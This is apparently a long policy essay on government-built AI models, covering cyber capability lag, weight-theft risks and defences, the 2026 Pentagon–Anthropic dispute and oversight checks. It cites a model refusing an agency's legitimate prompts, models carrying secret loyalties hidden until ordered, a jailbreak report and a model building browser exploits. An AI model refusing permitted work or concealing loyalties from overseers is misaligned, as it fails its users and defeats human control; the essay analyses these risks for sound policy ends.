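Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of eighteen months before. A well-funded government-built model might lag by about eighteen months. A unit that used such a model to check its own network for weaknesses would probably miss flaws that an attacker with a current model could exploit.

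Attackers also have open-weight models, which set a minimum standard for any government model in this work. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment with one such model, GLM-5.3. When software developers publish a security fix, the fix shows where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until the update reaches them. Working alone from such fixes, GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files from the computer of a user who visited the model's web page. A government model weaker than GLM-5.3 would therefore be weaker than a model any criminal group can download for free.

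A government that adapts an open-weight model for offensive cyber work may have to train back in abilities that the developer reduced. According to Maier, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The model's general scores are therefore a poor guide to its hacking ability.

But most cyber defence depends more on basic security than on having a better model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that attackers, including those who use AI, still mostly exploit old software, default passwords and exposed services. The answer to the Firefox attack is to deliver updates faster. An agency that neglects basic security would gain little from closing a one-year lag, while good basic security protects against many attacks even when the attacker has a better model.

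The lag hardly matters for records work. Models from 2024 or 2025 could summarise personnel files, fill in forms, and find the right report in an archive reasonably well. Even among frontier models, Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears in difficult, complex or long tasks.

Searching weapons data, for example to find how a particular alloy behaved in a 1983 test, mainly requires a model that can read the records. Helping a weapons scientist with a new calculation is harder, and the model's reasoning limits how well it can do so. Nobody has published tests of how much a year's lag in model capability hinders this kind of research, so the weapons laboratories' preference for o3 in their own work is the best available sign that they think general reasoning matters.

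Even for ordinary work, a lag causes a problem that tests don't measure. Staff know what the public models can do. The official who complained to Vincent about slow work on government systems blamed the software, but an old model would provoke the same complaint. Some people in that position will put sensitive material into a public chatbot because it is faster, which would defeat the purpose of a separate model.

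### The falling price of a fixed ability

The usual reply is that a government need not match the leading models, because a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. There is good evidence that it does. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The Decoder reported that open-weight models matched closed models from several months earlier on cyber tasks and cost much less to run. Fable 5.2 was cheaper and faster than the version it replaced.

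Those are mostly prices for running a model, but training costs follow the same pattern. If better chips and methods make training to a fixed standard four times cheaper each year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $60 million in two years. South Korea's A.X K1 took about 2.7 million chip-hours to pretrain. A 10,000-chip machine such as Lux could do the same work in 11 days, even if its chips were no faster than the Korean ones. The Energy Department could therefore pretrain a respectable general model every year on machines it already plans to have, if it gave the project enough time and staff.

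Falling prices are a good argument for a modest government-built model for records, translation and weapons data. Its users would get abilities that the public had a year or two earlier, and stealing a commercial model wouldn't let a thief study its weights. The argument doesn't work for cyber security, because lower prices also help attackers. By the time a government could cheaply build a model that writes exploits as well as the best of 2026, anyone could probably download one.

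The low cost of reproducing year-old ability also weakens the case for building a model when separation isn't important. The government could download an open-weight model with the same ability for free and run it on its own machines. If it trained its own model instead, it would be paying only for a separate lineage, and whether that is worth the price depends on how well it can keep the weights secret.

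## How well governments protect what they build

The US government has run secret laboratories since the 1940s, and foreign spies and its own employees have taken some of their most valuable work. AI companies have been important targets for only a few years. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a leading company's model weights, but the experts who assess the companies' defences don't think those defences would stop a determined state. A classified site would probably keep hackers out better than a company can, but the most damaging known losses from such sites came through people who were allowed to be there.

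### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study of model weights, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers in the matching class and any weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
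|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Up-to-date software, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A programme to detect insider threats, and software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
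| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, of the kind they can mount more than 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and encryption of the weights while the model runs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which can mount only a handful | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and very few trusted suppliers |

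The upper levels also require independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who breaks through one still faces the others. RAND asked for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessed passwords, bribery, armed break-ins and sending a spy to apply for a job. A strong defence against one does not make up for a weak defence against another. A company with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if an engineer leaves a second copy on a poorly guarded server.

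The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore a considered guess about what would work, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

### Where companies and classified sites stand

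In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that is trying to make SL5 possible, estimated in *Security* that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run on certain machines, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how much data can leave its network, but it does this with network settings, while SL4 calls for hardware.

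Both estimates come from outsiders, and companies publish little about their security because the details would help attackers. If the estimates are right, the companies could probably stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service that made stealing their weights a priority.

Nobody appears to have published a similar rating for a classified site. RAND's requirements for SL5 include protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. A site with that protection meets this requirement but might still lack others, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, chips with mathematically checked designs, or eight independent security layers. Some of the required equipment did not yet exist in 2024.

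Governments have an advantage over companies because a ministry can run a model on an isolated network for a few thousand people, while a company that serves millions of customers has to connect its model to the internet. RAND thought that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

### Spies at the weapons laboratories

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the first plutonium bomb. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with other British scientists. The site was fenced and censors read the mail, but Fuchs could leave with what he knew in his head and in his notes. In June 1945 he met a courier in Santa Fe and handed over a description of the bomb, including its plutonium core and the dimensions of its parts.

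The Americans had relied on Britain to vet Fuchs, and the British had discounted reports that he was a Communist. He confessed in January 1950, after codebreakers traced the leak to him through decrypted Soviet cables. By then the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist at Los Alamos, had independently given the Soviets information about the same design, and the United States never prosecuted him.

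The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had resisted the army's wish to confine each scientist to one part of the problem, because he thought open discussion would speed up the work. It probably did, but it also let a spy learn much more. AI projects face the same trade-off. Thiergart argues that limiting what each employee knows as strictly as secret American programmes typically do would make AI companies unacceptably unproductive. A government project trying to keep up with those companies would face similar pressure to let its researchers talk.

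In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing classified design information about seven American warheads, including the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. Part of the evidence was a document that a Chinese source had handed over in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the source, and it remains unclear why China would reveal what it knew. An intelligence assessment in April 1999 had also found that China obtained classified information by spying, and that this probably helped its weapons programme. But it could not separate the effect of spying from that of published research, contacts with foreign scientists and China's own work. Stanford scholars later criticised the Cox committee for factual errors and unsupported conclusions.

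Nobody has publicly established who leaked the W-88 information, or from which site. Investigators concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist who worked on weapons software at Los Alamos. A former head of counterintelligence at the laboratory pointed out that the same information had gone to hundreds of government and contractor addresses.

The investigators found no evidence that Lee had spied for China, but they discovered that, starting in 1993, he had moved files used to simulate nuclear weapons from the laboratory's classified computers to its unclassified network and then copied them onto portable tapes. Los Alamos did not notice until 1999. Investigators never found seven of the tapes, which Lee said he had destroyed.

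In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, some of which carried life sentences, but not with espionage. He spent about nine months in jail before trial, mostly in solitary confinement. An FBI agent later admitted that he had given the court inaccurate testimony that made Lee look deceptive. A weapons expert testified that almost all of the material was in the open literature, and it emerged that the government had raised the files' classification after Lee copied them. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and was released. The judge apologised to him and said that the officials responsible had embarrassed the whole country.

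The case poses problems for both sides of the argument about government models. One scientist got around the separation between a classified and an ordinary network, and the laboratory took six years to find out. The investigation also led some Asian American academic groups to call for a boycott of jobs at the weapons laboratories. An AI project that treated ancestry as grounds for suspicion would lose many of the researchers it needs.

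### The hacking tools that the NSA and CIA lost

Hacking tools resemble model weights more closely than warhead designs do, because anyone who gets a stolen copy can use it immediately. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Other attackers soon built EternalBlue into WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, which RAND's sources estimate caused more than $10 billion in damage.

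The NSA has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators considered whether an operator had left them on an outside computer during a mission, in which case no one would have had to break into a classified network. They also found that workers had been taking secrets home. Harold Martin, a contractor, had kept documents and files, reportedly about 50 terabytes, in his house, shed and car. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, had worked on secret material on his home computer, and Russian hackers reportedly stole some of it. Prosecutors did not charge either man with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

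More is known about how the CIA lost its hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, had copied them from a backup in April 2016. The network that held them was isolated from the internet, but the agency's own inquiry found that users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely, and that removable drives had no effective controls. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes.

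The inquiry into the theft of the CIA's hacking tools estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A frontier model would fit within the upper estimate, so an insider with similar access could have taken an entire model. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the tools almost a year later. The inquiry concluded that if a foreign state had taken them and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

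Hacking tools have to leave the building to be useful, while a model can stay in one guarded room and answer questions that analysts send it. But the military also wants AI on ships, aircraft and drones, which would need their own copies because they can lose contact with headquarters. An enemy could capture one of those copies.

### Remote attacks on the nuclear agency and the military

Hackers have twice got into the ordinary networks of the National Nuclear Security Administration. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations use to manage their networks. Thousands of customers installed the update, including the Energy Department. The department said the malware had stayed on business networks and had not affected the agency's essential national security work.

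In July 2025 attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state hackers. The Energy Department said the breach affected a very small number of its systems, partly because it had moved most of its document sharing to Microsoft's cloud. According to press reports, the hackers were not known to have taken sensitive or classified information. The department has not disclosed what, if anything, hackers took in either breach.

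Isolation seems to have worked both times, although an agency has little reason to announce a breach of its classified systems. Isolation failed in 2008, when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East and the malware spread to classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon took more than a year to clean it up and did not publicly confirm the incident until 2010.

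An AI project's security also depends on the laboratory's ordinary networks. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that much of the work around a classified model, such as preparing data and training scientific models, often happens on less restricted systems. Chinese hackers have used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach data held by their targets' suppliers. A thief might find the training recipe, or an early version of a model, on a partner's computer without reaching the classified network.

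CSIS also suggests that working with nuclear laboratories could deter some attackers. Stealing commercial secrets near nuclear systems might look like preparation for war, so a cautious state would see a greater risk of retaliation. The same misreading could also turn ordinary spying into a crisis.

### The companies' record

In the best-documented case, the Justice Department accused Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, of taking more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for companies in China. Prosecutors said he copied the files' contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which avoided Google's systems for detecting copied files. The original charges, in March 2024, were four counts of trade secret theft, each carrying up to ten years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times'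 *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

Ding took information about chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, but no model weights. That information would still be valuable to a foreign developer. He took it from an ordinary corporate network and, like Lee, took material that his job allowed him to see.

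Other companies have also had lapses:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. The company told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the press more than a year later.
- In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.
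- In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. It happened on the day the company opened the model to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

The Mythos Preview breach let outsiders use the model, which is less serious than losing its weights. But it showed that a contractor can undo a restriction meant to keep a dangerous model away from the public.

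In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Citing court filings, The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that the engineer, a Saudi citizen, had asked one of OpenAI's AI agents which rooms the leadership used. Prosecutors also say he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The charge carries a maximum of five years in prison, and he has not been convicted. OpenAI dismissed him, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

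AI companies are now copying government security methods. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected this to continue.

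### Insiders, suppliers and silence

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people, while others thought so low a limit was unnecessary or impractical.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who can copy the weights. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. This figure is invented for illustration. With 30 such people, the chance that at least one steals the weights is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^30, or about 1.5%. With 1,000 people it is about 39%. About 170 people would produce the 8% yearly risk of theft assumed for the separate model in the earlier worked example.

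The risk of insiders stealing the weights comes mainly from engineers and administrators, because an analyst who types questions into a chat window can't copy them. A classified model could therefore have thousands of users without much more risk of this kind. Schulte was an engineer, and Edward Snowden, who took a large archive from the NSA in 2013, was a contractor who administered computer systems. A government model could have very few administrators because it would run in few places, whereas a company serves a public model from many data centres.

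Governments can also vet people more thoroughly than companies can. They can examine finances and foreign contacts, repeat the checks for years, and threaten long prison sentences. But Schulte, Martin and Pho all had clearances. Thiergart thinks US clearance is too slow for the AI industry, which cannot replace its many foreign technical staff. Limiting a project to cleared citizens would make it somewhat harder for foreign governments to recruit its staff, but would also make the project weaker at AI.

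A government-exclusive model allows strict security where it matters most. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger protection for the internal models that pose the greatest risk, including versions without safety limits, instead of one standard for a whole company. A company could then put its military model in a classified facility with a small cleared staff while its other researchers worked normally. But thieves would know which model to target, and it would be more valuable to them if it had learned secrets they could extract by questioning it.

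Contractors weaken both kinds of project. They run the weapons laboratories and supply much of the equipment and software. In October 2026 Nextgov reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach. Prompt updates are becoming more important. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the average time between the discovery of a flaw and a working attack has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to about ten hours. On an isolated network, staff have to check each update and carry it across, so a flaw may stay open longer, though an outsider would still need a way in to exploit it.

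The chip makers that the government would share with commercial AI companies are targets too. In November 2026, Nvidia investigated whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had acknowledged a relationship with a business executive who, the New York Times reported, was gathering information for Beijing (PBS News, *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy*, 2026). Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had suffered (Evertiq, *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by foreign intelligence*, 2026). There is no evidence that anyone tampered with a chip, but a spy with access to Nvidia's designs could learn about the hardware that runs both government and commercial models.

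Secrecy makes these risks harder to judge. RAND's government experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. A company's customers and investors may demand an explanation after a breach, but an agency can classify both the breach and any review of it, and may then repeat the mistake. Much of what the public knows about the CIA's failures comes from an inquiry that a senator released in 2020, three years after it was completed.

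Protecting a model's weights would not protect the methods used to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some training methods can leak from a company through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limits on data transfers would not stop such leaks, just as the fence at Los Alamos did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing on atomic secrets. A rival that learned a government's methods would still have to train its own model and would not have an exact copy to study, but it might catch up sooner.

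### Hardware that holds the weights and never releases them

Security engineers want to make it physically difficult for anyone, including an administrator, to copy a model. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

Normally a server decrypts the weights before its chips use them, and someone who controls the server can copy them then. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read. To receive the key, the chip has to send a signed statement of the software it is running, and it does not get the key if an administrator has altered that software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the best next step, though it was not yet ready for large-scale use.

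RAND recommended developing a tamper-proof module for AI that would accept a question and return an answer but never release the model's weights. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar sealed devices, called hardware security modules. An employee can send a payment to the device for signing, but no command makes it release the key, and many of these devices erase the key if someone opens the case. Building one for AI would be much harder because a key fits in less than a kilobyte, while weights fill terabytes. The model also uses its weights for every word it writes, so the sealed device would have to contain many powerful AI chips.

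A cheaper measure is to limit how fast data can leave the room. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and 1,000 people use the model at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. Their output totals about 200 kilobytes a second. If the hardware allows no more than that, a thief who used the whole connection would need about 116 days to get the weights out. A room serving a million people at once would need a limit 1,000 times as high, and the thief could finish in under three hours.

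This is one of the strongest arguments for a government model with few users. A company can divide its traffic among many sites, each with its own limit, but if the million users were spread across 100 sites, a thief at any one of them would still need only 12 days. Some of RAND's experts doubted such limits, saying they could not work without severely hindering legitimate use. AI agents can exchange far more text than a person can read, so a government using them would also need a higher limit.

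None of this hardware would stop an insider from taking a copy stored outside it. Schulte took a backup, so a sealed module would have made no difference if the same data had also been on an ordinary drive. The riskiest time is training, when the weights change constantly, the machines save copies in case of a crash, and engineers need to look inside the model. A laboratory that retrains its model regularly, as the NNSA wants to do, would face this risk each time. The weapons laboratories' federated training would also make it hard to keep the weights in one sealed place, because it sends them between sites.

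Several groups are trying to turn these ideas into something that can be built. Thiergart's task force has more than 50 participants, including AI company staff, national security officials and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of the requirements. It concentrates on preparations that take years, such as building facilities and buying hardware, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. A government that began building a model now would probably have to train the first versions without SL5 protection.

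The hardware does not depend on who owns the model. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5 and argues that AI will make weaker attackers more dangerous. The government could pay for that effort and share classified threat intelligence with the companies, as Gekker and colleagues recommend. Military investigators say they already help companies guard against spies. Some executives call that help one-sided, according to DiMolfetta's *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (2026). If the sealed devices work, companies could install them too, and the government would gain less from having its own model.

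## Who controls a government model, and who checks it

A government that trains a model and keeps the weights does not need a supplier's permission to use it. Some officials would see that as the main attraction. Doing without a supplier also removes one of the few outsiders who could object to how the government uses the model. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in public and in court over whether a supplier should have any say in that use.

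### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon added Claude Gov, the edition for national security customers, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon contract Anthropic won in July 2025 was to run for two years. Claude customers agree by contract to a usage policy. The military's version was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement.

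In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*.

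Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to the military, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

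Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

The law that Hegseth cited in his formal letter defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, wrote the memo justifying the label. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we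 are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Lin found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

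The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Because the rulings concern different laws, both stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and defence work, but it can't bar its contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

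On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

The government was not united during this period. According to press reports cited by Lin, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos in April. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

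### How long it took to replace Claude

In March, insiders told Axios that rival models might need months to come close to Claude for military work (*How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*). Michael, however, thought the leading models were largely interchangeable, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* reported that he was "pretty confident" of finishing within six months.

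A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But staff also had to disconnect every tool that relied on Claude, and the replacements had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that staff would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

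A Pentagon memo of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to replace Claude. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC story cited in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon missed the deadline by more than a month. The replacement therefore took about seven months.

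A government-built model would have spared the Pentagon its dispute with Anthropic. But if the department relied on one model of its own and found a serious fault in it, it might have no cleared alternative ready. In March, by contrast, several companies were competing to replace Anthropic.

### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. Michael called it undemocratic for a vendor to try to impose stricter limits than the law does. Hegseth thought a software company should not choose which targets its customer may bomb, just as an aircraft manufacturer does not.

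Officials also had practical objections. They told Axios that the two exceptions had too many grey areas to work with. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which seems impractical during a missile attack. The appeals court majority was also concerned about the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

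Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His objection to surveillance was about what the law allows. Axios noted that the Pentagon can already collect information such as social media posts and concealed-carry permits. A few of these records reveal little, but a model could combine millions of them into a profile of every citizen, and "all lawful uses" might permit that. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

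The democratic argument is strong against a vendor that demands a role in operations, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy. A supplier that declines to sell has not overruled anyone, so the argument is also a better reason to buy from someone else than to punish the company.

Anthropic's limits were a weaker check on the government than either side implied. Lin found that the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the safeguard couldn't block anything. If an official had used Claude to monitor Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak.

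The limits did make the Pentagon's demand public, because the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to remove them and Anthropic refused. OpenAI took a classified contract as Anthropic lost its place, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public, according to Scientific American. If the Pentagon had owned the model, Hegseth could have removed the limits with an internal memo.

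A vendor's ethical commitments are still an unreliable safeguard, because companies compete for contracts, change leaders and can drop a policy at any time. Each vendor also controls a powerful model that it could misuse.

### A model that answers to a few officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a more serious danger. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and civil servants, and those helpers could refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group may no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make this easier:

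- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, instead of to the law.
- Someone involved in training could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would hide until an order came.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, strategic planning or weapons design that nobody else could match.

A government-exclusive model could contribute to all three risks. The officials who run it would decide what it refuses to do, few outsiders could examine it for hidden loyalties, and it would be built to give the government exclusive access. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to control the most advanced AI partly because officers can refuse illegal orders, but Davidson and colleagues worry that AI will make those officers unnecessary.

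The danger depends heavily on what the model can do and what it can reach. In March Kahn described Claude's role on classified networks as closer to that of a chatbot, with no ability to launch a weapon. A government model that trailed the public ones by a year or two would give its owners little exclusive advantage, because journalists, courts and opposition parties could use better ones. The argument about exclusive abilities therefore applies mainly to a project that leads the field, which is what advocates of a national effort want. Even an inferior model's loyalty is a risk if the model replaces people who might have refused or reported an order.

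Davidson and colleagues also include the heads of AI companies among the people who could seize power, so leaving all the best models in private hands is not a solution either. They favour spreading access among several institutions, testing models for secret loyalties, and training models to refuse to help with a coup. The last measure complicates the Pentagon's objection to built-in limits, because a model that never refuses its commander is more dependable in battle but also more dangerous if that commander breaks the law.

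### Law, inspectors, Congress and shared approval

Supporters of government control reply that a democracy already has better checks than a vendor's contract. The Pentagon says mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. Inspectors general and congressional committees also have legal powers that Anthropic lacks. Inspectors general investigate their own departments and report to Congress, and committees can question officials about secret programmes in closed hearings.

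Official checks have failed before, mostly when a programme was secret. From 2006 a secret court repeatedly approved an NSA programme that collected Americans' phone records in bulk, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew of it. The public learned the details in 2013 from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law the government relied on had never authorised the programme, although the secret court and the committees had accepted the government's reading of it.

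Inspectors general depend on the president's tolerance to keep their jobs. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including the Pentagon's. Members of Congress criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while officials worked with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

The Anthropic case tested the legal procedure for excluding a supplier, which requires the defence secretary to consult officials, consider milder measures and explain the risk to Congress. In his letters to the committees, Hegseth did not say what milder measures he had considered, and the government conceded in court that it had made procedural errors. These failures came to light because the decision harmed a company that could afford to sue. If a government loosened the limits on its own model, there would be no such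 obvious plaintiff.

Shared approval would add a check before anyone misuses the model. Suppose that searching Americans' data with it requires consent from a department lawyer, an inspector general and a judge, and that each would wrongly approve an unlawful request 20% of the time. If they decide independently, all three approve it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one leader has picked all three for their loyalty and that they would all approve the leader's unlawful request. The chance that all three approve it rises to 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008). These numbers are invented, but they show why who appoints the approvers matters more than how many there are.

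The US government tried splitting control of a key in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. The government could recover each chip's key to listen in on calls, but it split the key between two agencies so that neither could listen in alone. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch. A model's owner could do better by giving a court or Congress one share of the key to the model's weights. Confidential computing could enforce the split, since the chips would decrypt the weights only after every holder had agreed. But that would protect against misuse only if no unencrypted copy of the weights existed elsewhere.

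### Finding faults in a model that outsiders cannot use

The millions of people who use a popular commercial model also help test it. Within three days of Anthropic releasing Fable, the US government had a report from Amazon researchers about a way past the model's safeguards. Everyday use also reveals less dramatic faults. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's legitimate prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

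A classified model has fewer users, and they make a narrower range of requests. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations and one affected user in a hundred reports it. In a public model with ten million conversations a day, the fault would appear ten times a day and users would report it about once every ten days. In a classified model with 2,000 users who each hold 50 conversations a day, it would appear once every ten days and users would report it about once every 1,000 days, by which time the agency should have replaced the model.

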